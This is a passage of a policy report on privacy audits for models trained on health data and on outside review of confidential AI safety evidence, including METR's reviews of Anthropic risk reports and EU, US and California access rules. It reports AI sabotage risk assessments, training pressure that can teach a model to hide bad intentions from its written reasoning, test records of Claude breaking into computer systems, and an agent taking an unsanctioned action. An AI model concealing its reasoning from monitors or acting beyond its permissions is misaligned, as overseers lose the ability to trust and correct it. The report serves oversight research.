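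*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes an audit that avoids this problem by scoring each person separately. It uses 1,014 records on health risks in pregnancy. The researchers drew 4,000 sets of 507 records, with each record in exactly 2,000 sets, so they could compare the model's confidence about each woman with and without her record. The paper cautions that even an audit like this measures exposure only to the attacks it tries and cannot establish differential privacy.

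The model in that audit is a newer kind that developers train on other data, and the user gives it the confidential records only when asking for a prediction. Its weights therefore contain nothing about these patients, but its predictions can still leak information about them. *TabPATE* (2026) tested such models against attackers who saw either the answer alone or the probabilities behind it, with and without the ability to add their own examples. In all four situations, the predictions leaked information about whether a particular record was among the confidential ones.

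None of these studies tested a model awaiting release from a research environment, so they do not provide a leak rate that a checker could apply to a new release request.

### Checks before and after training

GRAIMATTER recommends that researchers discuss the risk of disclosure when they apply for the data, well before there is a model to check. Their application should set out the risks and controls in enough detail for reviewers to judge them. They should also provide a standard description of the model's inputs. The research environment should withhold some of the data from the researchers so that staff can use it to assess the finished model. The organisation responsible for the data should approve the checking process. DARE UK also recommends that environments charge for this work and consider hiring outsiders for the most technical parts.

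*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, software for these checks. It comes from the same line of work as ACRO, which checks ordinary tables and regressions. Researchers build their model with a modified version of the usual tools. Before training starts, the software compares their settings with the environment's limits, which are stored in a file they cannot edit. For example, it would warn the researcher about a decision tree whose settings allow a branch to contain only one person, a default in widely used software. This early warning can save days of computing on a model that would never pass.

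When the researcher asks to release the model, SACRO-ML checks for settings that have changed since training, runs simulated attacks and writes a report for the output checkers. One attack gives the tester full lists of who was and was not in the training data, which a real attacker would lack. If membership is hard to infer even then, it should be harder for anyone else. But this attack works from the model's predictions, so it may miss something that a person could find in the weights.

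Another attack removes one fact from a record and tries to recover it using the model. Suppose it correctly recovers blood pressure for 12 percent of patients in the training data and 6 percent of other patients. The ratio is 2, and Smith and colleagues count anything above 1 as a leak. The comparison matters because any useful model improves guesses about everyone, and only the extra accuracy for training patients comes from their own records.

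People still decide whether to release a model. Under Eastern England SDE's (2026) procedure for its secure data environment, researchers document the model's purpose and training. Output checkers then use the SACRO-ML results to approve the model, send it back for changes or refuse its release. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns 28 tasks to researchers, checkers, data owners and other staff, and marks each as something they must, should or could do. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked information would be, so that a low-risk model needs less work.

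The tests leave some gaps. GRAIMATTER did not consider what someone could learn by comparing two models trained on the same patients, which is a new form of the implicit samples problem. Tests also cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an environment cannot recall a model once it is public.

Facilities differ on whether to release models. UK LLC lets researchers use AI methods inside its environment, but its May 2026 policy bars them from bringing a model in or taking one out. HIC, the University of Dundee's centre, releases models, although its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* warns that requests often involve several teams and take longer. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* reports that data owners it consulted thought simulated attacks gave enough assurance for release. The platform still decided to keep releases to a minimum,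 which seems the sounder choice given what such tests can prove.

### Releasing weights, answering queries or adding noise

Instead of releasing an ordinary model, a trusted research environment can keep the model inside and let outsiders query it, or require researchers to train it with differential privacy.

| Option | Cost in accuracy | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | None | Anyone can attack the model for as long as copies exist |
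| Keep the model inside and answer queries | None, if the answers are exact | Users learn about individuals from the answers |
| Train with differential privacy, then release | Varies; greatest for small groups | Weak settings, and facts about whole groups |

Query access lets the environment identify users, block them, limit the number of questions they ask and require them to sign a contract. But *TabPATE* shows that answers alone can be enough to reveal membership in the training data, and a limit on each user is weaker if several users cooperate. DARE UK therefore recommends that an outside party test the limits. Somebody also has to run the service for as long as hospitals depend on it.

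Differential privacy is the only one of these options with a guarantee that covers future attacks. If an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a person's record was or was not used, the most certain the attacker can become is:

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

That is 52 percent when ε is 0.1, 73 percent when it is 1, and more than 99.99 percent when it is 10.

There is no standard figure for the accuracy lost, because it depends on ε, the method and the amount of data. As a rough example, if seven of the ten patients in one branch of a decision tree returned to hospital, the predicted risk for that branch is 70 percent. With an ε of 1, noise typically changes the count by about one, so the prediction becomes 60 or 80 percent. In a branch with 700 returns among 1,000 patients, the same noise changes the prediction by only a tenth of a percentage point. Patients with rare conditions would therefore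 get the least reliable predictions, although helping them is often a reason to train a model on a whole country's records.

The guarantee also does not cover facts about whole groups. DARE UK imagines a model which reveals that every man aged 45 to 55 who came for treatment had traces of cocaine in his body.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues for releasing no large models at all. Researchers would test the model inside the environment and take out only what they had learned, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Checkers understand findings of that kind, and other scientists can challenge them. The proposal suits research into treatments better than it suits prediction tools, since a doctor who wants a risk estimate for the next patient needs the model or some way to query it. It also makes results harder to reproduce. *A hierarchical approach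 for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) objects that other scientists cannot repeat a study if the model can never leave.

### The dispute over Foresight

Keeping a model inside a secure environment leaves open whether researchers should have trained it. That was the main issue in the dispute over Foresight, which researchers at University College London and King's College London trained inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. When the researchers announced the project in May 2025, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) said the model and the data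 would remain under strict NHS control.

The data included family doctors' records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that anyone was using them to train an AI model. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The doctors did not allege a leak, but Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", according to RCGP (2025).

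NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England said that only approved researchers had worked on the model, that staff checked all results before any left the secure environment, and that a doctors' advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement.

medConfidential (2025) disputed the importance of that last point in a complaint to the ICO. The advisory group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on Foresight began in 2023, and the complaint found no mention of the model in the group's public minutes. Both accounts can be true. The agreement covered a broad programme on Covid-19 and heart disease, and Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that coordinated it, approved individual projects within it. The disagreement is therefore over whether approval for the programme was also approval to train a general model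 of patients' health.

medConfidential also objected that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had called the data anonymised. The NHS had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers, but each person's medical events remained linked. A mother of three could be unique from the dates of her deliveries alone, and anyone who recognised her would have the rest of her history.

The view of the regulator, the ICO, is known mainly through its critics. medConfidential says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data. In September 2025, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) recorded that the ICO had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model from someone who had asked for it.

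In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint saying that, when the pause began, they had trained several versions of the model and begun to evaluate them, but had not yet asked to export any results. medConfidential cites this passage and asks what the claims of success in 2025 were based on. The question is fair for NHS England's case study, which says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The announcement, however, mostly described what the model could do in future, and the team had already published results from an earlier version tested at two NHS trusts.

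medConfidential also argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the regulator, because it credits a senior HDR UK scientist with having "coordinated approvals" and tells people who want the data to contact the charity. Neither statement settles who made the decisions, since an organisation can handle applications without having the final say.

A new official direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the Covid-19 records, so a future application might not face the same objection about purpose. But the researchers had not submitted Foresight for approval, according to medConfidential, and NHS England does not appear to have lifted the pause by early December 2026.

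## How do outsiders already review confidential AI safety evidence and publish findings?

AI companies let a few outside reviewers read confidential safety evidence and publish their conclusions, much as a data centre lets researchers publish results from records that stay in the centre. The main difference is that the company under review usually decides what the reviewers must leave out. Governments also get access through agreements or laws, but much of what companies tell them stays private.

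### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's Claude models might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

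According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the full report in August, along with the version Anthropic planned to publish. The team also read a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

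METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company knew of no reason why the model's test results would be misleading. To check for misrepresentation, it then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR could not publish the company's answers.

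Anthropic revised parts of the report after a question from METR. It had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. Most of the cuts concerned how Anthropic trains its models and how the models differ from one another. METR found them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked every one, so readers could trust that nothing else had been cut.

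Two of the cuts mattered to METR's conclusions. One covered how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and the other covered how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's request, the public report describes the kind of information METR received on both points. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so readers were indirectly relying on Anthropic's word for them.

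A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. The two organizations informally agreed that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets and not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes to the text.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 also went through a review before publication. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts were details of a similar checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts had not affected the conclusions, and thought such a review reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

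### Four more reviews in 2026

METR's *Updates* lists four further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. The terms changed over the year.

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review | Changes before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point |
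| May | Unpublished supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| October | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| November | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this | METR describes every cut that mattered to its conclusions |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR examined each of five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and the fifth as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that redacting the fifth also protected Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It could only recommend this, whereas an output checker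 who reached the same view could have released that part.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions. In the second review, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what the exchange changed.

The May review gives the clearest example of an error that an outsider could find only with access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and it reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the unpublished details showed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR called the public statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic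 to correct it.

METR also noticed that the most reassuring answer on the form was a chance of "<50%", so an employee who chose it might have meant 1 percent or 49 percent. It concluded that the report's evidence did not show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but did not.

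In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected different terms in future.

### Reviewers inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

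Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks but can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

On 5 November, METR published its first large study based on extensive access to a company, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, although they used Anthropic's models free of charge. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic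 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

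The result is like a statistical table with blanked cells, where readers know what is missing but can't see the contents. This is much better than silent deletion. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate from it. Nobody outside the company can use that evidence to make their own estimate.

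The same day, METR published the fourth of its 2026 reviews, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared what the public and private versions of the risk report said about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The public version said AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

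The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. A reviewer checking only for secrets would have had no reason to object. Research data centres have the same limitation, since the Census Bureau clears results for confidentiality but does not vouch for their quality. A safety finding needs review for both confidentiality and quality, because the company has an interest in how the finding sounds.

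Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, not an outside reviewer.

### How METR protects what it learns

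METR's controls on its own staff resemble the "people" and "settings" parts of the Five Safes. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background and reference checks, and training in which new employees practise answering awkward questions. When a company provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its output. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

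METR warns that employees should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because listeners can use such answers to work out which models they can access. Output checkers would recognize this problem, since readers can find a hidden count by subtraction.

These controls have to withstand real attacks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, someone stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

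Preparing evidence for an outsider can also uncover missed cases before the outsider reads it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

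### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and publishes its own findings. It has relied on companies' cooperation, not legal powers, for access. In a May 2024 update, it concealed the identity of the five models it had tested by labelling them with colours such as Red and Purple, but it now names them.

The institute's reports on hacking ability give detailed scores. On the hardest level of its standard challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference the institute considered within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult problem in under 11 minutes at a cost of $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models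 in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

Success rates and costs are like the averages that a data centre releases. They help a government or a company judge the danger without explaining how to break into anything. A full record of one successful attack would be more like an individual's row of data, and a criminal might be able to follow it as instructions. However, outsiders cannot check from a success rate alone how the institute counted a success. They would need access to the same models and challenges to repeat the test.

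The institute has also published a report on a failure in its own testing, in which an AI agent took an unsanctioned action. Anthropic identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and says it plans to do its own assessment of the test records.

### California's rules on redaction

These arrangements depend on what companies agree to, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

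The act lets a developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information is missing and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, so it will still exist if investigators want it. But no official has to approve a redaction before publication, and the act does not require an outsider such as METR to compare the published version with the full text.

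California receives some safety information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

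From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Anonymising the incidents will be hard because few companies build models of this size. If the report described a single incident, readers might guess the company from the news. A data centre with a minimum count of ten would not release a count of one.

The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees outside those roles do not get this protection, though other whistleblower laws may cover them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

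### The EU's powers to inspect

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger rights of access. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.

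To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the act, officials may request only strictly necessary data, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. These duties apply to everyone involved in enforcement, which would include an outside expert.

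Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights. Since November 2025, people who work for a developer have been able to report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, anonymously or by name, through a secure online channel. EU whistleblower protection has covered people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026.

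In principle, the AI Office can learn more than METR did in 2025, and it does not need the company's permission. But the act does not require it to publish what an evaluation finds. The Commission could order changes to a model because of an evaluation, and the public might learn very little about why.

### Access before release in the United States

The rules of the American arrangement are the least public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

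It soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

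The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. The Census Bureau likewise keeps the settings of its concentration rule secret, but it publishes the rule itself, who applies it, and how to appeal to a higher board. Secrecy about the framework's terms makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat companies alike, or what a company has to do to comply.

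### Compared with output checking

METR's work has the most in common with a research data centre. In both, approved people examine material that readers cannot see, under confidentiality rules, and someone reviews the text before release. METR's four questions about redactions also resemble principles-based checking, because both involve weighing the harm of releasing a detail against its value to readers.

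A Census Bureau official who refuses to release an average is protecting the people or firms in the records, and usually has no stake in the researcher's conclusion. Anthropic has the final say over redactions to METR's evidence, and it redacts to protect itself. A trade secret and an embarrassing fact can appear in the same paragraph, and a company can honestly overestimate how much harm publishing that paragraph would do. METR's right to disclose redactions discourages abuse, but it does not let anyone overrule a redaction. SB 53 also leaves the first decision about what to redact with the company.

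There are also few published rules on what confidential information may be released. SB 53 lists acceptable reasons for a redaction, but a reason such as "trade secrets" doesn't make clear whether a company may withhold the amount of computing power behind a model. A researcher in a British data centre can find out before starting work that a count below ten will probably fail the output check, whereas METR's staff had to wait for Anthropic's decisions on their draft after 11 weeks of work.

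Data centres generally keep a record of each request and decision, but they seldom publish it. METR's November table is the closest thing to such a record for AI safety, and it covers only one study of one company. If companies and governments kept similar tables for every review, outsiders could at least check whether bad news is redacted more often than good news.

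## Could a regulator act on an AI safety report without receiving weights or hazardous details?

A regulator could make some decisions without a copy of the model or the dangerous material used to test it. For example, to establish that a developer left bad results out of a published test, the regulator needs to know how many times the developer ran the test, how many runs went badly and which ones it published. Examiners could read this evidence in a secure room and release only a vetted finding, which states the conclusion without the protected detail.

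### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its new model can break into company networks without human help. Under its published policy, it treats a model as dangerous if the model completes more than 50 of the test's 100 tasks, and it delays release until stronger safeguards are ready. The developer publishes two runs, with scores of 38 and 41, and releases the model. An employee then tells the regulator that the developer ran the test five times and left out the runs that went badly.

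Two cleared examiners read the logs in a secure room and find that the missing runs scored 56, 58 and 61. They propose a finding: "Three of the five runs exceeded the developer's own danger threshold. The developer published only the other two." The tasks, prompts, model answers and weights stay in the room. The regulator uses the finding to order the developer to correct its published results and apply the safeguards it promised.

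Leaving out runs can make a test almost meaningless. Suppose a model has an even chance of exceeding the threshold in any one run. A developer that runs the test twice and publishes both scores has a one in four chance of two reassuring results. If it runs the test five times and chooses which two scores to publish, the chance rises to 81 percent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of selective publication, in which an AI lab tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the top scorer.

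The case assumes that leaving out the runs breaks a rule and that the regulator has a right to see the logs. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission such rights, but METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

### The Five Safes applied to the case

The project is to find out whether the developer left out valid runs that would have changed its published result. Limiting the examiners to that question stops them from searching the logs for anything embarrassing. An American research data centre would not accept this purpose, because nobody may use its records to enforce rules against a particular firm. A developer that expects a regulator to read its logs has a reason to keep fewer of them, so the law would have to require complete records.

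Reviewers need to understand both AI testing and hacking, and to have no stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they examine, but acknowledges that many of the experts hold shares in AI companies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

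For the setting, Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, such as on-site document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file a visitor opens. If the developer runs the room, it can see from that record that the examiners went straight to one test, and infer that somebody told them where to look. The regulator or a third party should therefore run the room and keep the record.

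The examiners could start with just a list of runs with dates, model versions, settings and scores, which would reveal the omission. This follows the proposal in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) to give outside researchers "minimal sufficient access", so that they could study advanced models while the risk of the models spreading stayed low. But the list would not show whether the omitted runs were valid. The developer might reply that a faulty scoring program had counted failures as successes. To check, the examiners would have to read some of the hazardous tasks and answers, but they still would not need the weights.

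The output is a finding that has to be about a particular firm, because the regulator will act against that firm. The checker therefore can't aim to prevent readers from learning about a particular firm, as a data centre's checker does, and instead withholds dangerous knowledge, genuine trade secrets and clues to the employee's identity.

### A release test for each sentence

The checker could ask five questions about every sentence in the draft:

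- Does the legal decision need it?
- Does it add dangerous knowledge?
- Does it expose a trade secret?
- Does it point to the employee?
- What does it reveal beside earlier releases?

The table applies these questions to seven sentences that the examiners might draft.

| Draft sentence | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test five times. | None | Release |
| Three of the five runs exceeded the developer's own danger threshold. | Criminals learn that the model is worth trying | Release, perhaps after a delay |
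| The developer published only the other two. | None | Release |
| The average score over the five runs was 50.8. | Readers can subtract the published scores | Withhold |
| The model did best when the prompt suggested a particular way in. | Gives criminals a method | Withhold |
| The three unpublished runs used 12 times as much computing power. | May be a trade secret | Reword |
| Managers chose which runs to publish at a meeting on 3 March. | Few people knew about the meeting | Withhold |

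The average is a problem because the developer has already published two of the five scores:

5 × 50.8 = 254

254 − 38 − 41 = 175

175 ÷ 3 = 58.3

Readers would learn that the unpublished runs averaged 58.3. A checker could reasonably release the figure anyway, since Britain's AI Security Institute routinely publishes success rates. But the shorter finding is enough for the order, which depends only on whether the runs exceeded 50. Researchers can similarly release the direction of an effect without its size. If the law tied the fine to the scores, the checker would have to reconsider.

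The sentence about computing power is harder to judge. The developer may argue that the three runs should not count because it gave the model an unrealistic amount of computing power. Readers need to know whether this objection is valid, but the amount may be a genuine secret. The examiners could address the objection without revealing the amount by stating, if true, that all five runs used settings available to paying customers.

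Publishing even the central sentence would help criminals a little, because they would learn that the model is good at hacking. The regulator could issue its order privately and publish the finding once the safeguards are working. The delay should have a fixed limit, because a long one would leave customers relying on a test result that the regulator knows is misleading.

### How a finding can identify the employee

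A fact that only three employees know can identify its source in the same way that a table cell of three people can reveal someone's income. Suppose three people attended a meeting on 3 March. If the finding mentions the meeting, managers know that one of the three probably spoke to the regulator. If two of them deny it and the managers believe them, the third is the only remaining suspect.

The checker could therefore set a minimum, such as 10, for the number of employees who knew each fact in the finding. But a combination of facts can still identify someone. Suppose 12 employees could open the test logs and 10 received an email about which scores to publish. A finding that drew on only the logs or only the email would meet the minimum. If only two employees had access to both, a finding that drew on both would narrow the suspects to those two.

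A regulator would find this harder to check than a table. A data centre knows who is in each cell, but the regulator may not know who attended a meeting or opened a file, and asking the developer would reveal why the regulator wanted to know. The employee may be able to help, though people often misjudge how widely information has spread in a company.

It would be safer for the employee if every fact in the finding came from the logs and none from the employee's report. The regulator could also request the logs of all the developer's dangerous capability tests, so that the request does not single out one test. Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling company logs to detect selective disclosure. Routine inspections of this kind would also help protect employees, because a finding might have come from a random sample instead of a report. They would offer little protection if they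 were rare.

None of this protects the source if only three employees knew about the missing runs, because any useful finding would reveal that one of them had probably talked. The regulator should warn the employee who reported them before acting, and legal protection from retaliation would matter more than careful wording. Under California's SB 53, an engineer who happened to see the logs might not have that protection.

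### Where the comparison with data centres breaks down

A data centre can require at least ten people behind each figure because adding people makes each one harder to pick out. No equivalent number exists for hazard, because a description of how the model got past a firewall is just as useful to a criminal whether it comes from one run or 1,000. Someone who understands hacking has to read each sentence and judge what it would newly allow a capable criminal to do. Two specialists may disagree, and they have no formula like the p% rule to settle it.

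Trade secrets cause a related problem. A single average from millions of records usually reveals very little, but a developer's most valuable secret might be one sentence, such as a description of the training data that made its model good at programming. A short finding is therefore not necessarily safe. Rounding and combining groups would not help, because removing half of such a sentence may make it useless to readers, and publishing the whole sentence may reveal something worth millions to a rival.

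The developer also has a conflict of interest that a statistical office usually lacks. It holds the evidence while under investigation, so it could delay, give the examiners an edited copy, or call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. The developer should be able to identify its secrets, because it knows them best, but someone else should decide what to withhold.

The logs may also be incomplete. If the developer had deleted two more bad runs, a regulator who wrote "three of the five runs" would be wrong and would have unintentionally vouched for the developer's records. The wording "three of the five runs in the developer's logs" is safer.

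Examiners can check computing bills for signs of missing runs. Suppose a developer reports five runs of 40 hours each, but was billed for 280 hours of computing time for this test. The developer then has to explain the other 80 hours, which is enough time for two more runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting for the most demanding audits, along with comparisons between public and private documents. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. They warn that accounting for computing power is technically difficult, and that less demanding audits will probably have to rely on a company's unverified figures.

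### Replies, appeals and overcautious checkers

The developer needs to see the draft finding before the regulator acts on it, because the examiners may have misread the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set opportunities to correct factual errors and add evidence. Auditors would record each reply and their response to it, so that readers could see both. A deadline would stop the developer from using its replies to delay the decision.

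The regulator can more easily give the developer a fair chance to reply if it bases its finding entirely on the logs. The developer already has the logs, so it can challenge the evidence without seeing the employee's report. If the regulator relied on something only the employee had said, the developer would have a stronger claim to see the report, and the employee would be in more danger.

An appeal requires a sealed record of the logs, the full draft, the developer's reply and the reason for every deletion. A cleared judge could read it in the secure room. Instead of storing hazardous files, the regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a file. An independent custodian could hold the record itself, because the regulator could not use the fingerprint to recover a file the developer had deleted.

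The public would still have to trust the judge, because people who cannot read the logs cannot check whether the scoring program was faulty. The regulator could reduce the need for trust by having a second team score the three runs without knowing the first team's results, and by publishing whether the teams agreed.

Checkers may also withhold too much. A checker who releases a dangerous detail may face an inquiry, but hardly anyone will notice if the same checker removes a harmless sentence. Several remedies could make needless deletions easier to see and reverse:

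- The checker gives a written reason for each deletion, based on one of the five questions.
- The published finding states how many sentences the checker removed and for which reasons.
- An independent arbitrator can restore a sentence at the request of the examiners or the developer.
- Deletions expire after a fixed period unless the checker renews them.
- The regulator tests its checkers with sample drafts, and counts needless deletions as well as dangerous releases.

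The arbitrator matters most, because the other measures can expose a bad deletion but not overturn it. Brundage and colleagues also propose arbitration for disputes over redactions. Under their plan, the company's board and some regulators would receive the full audit report, and the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Nobody appears to have taken a real AI case through all these steps, but parts of the procedure exist elsewhere. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request private data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU.

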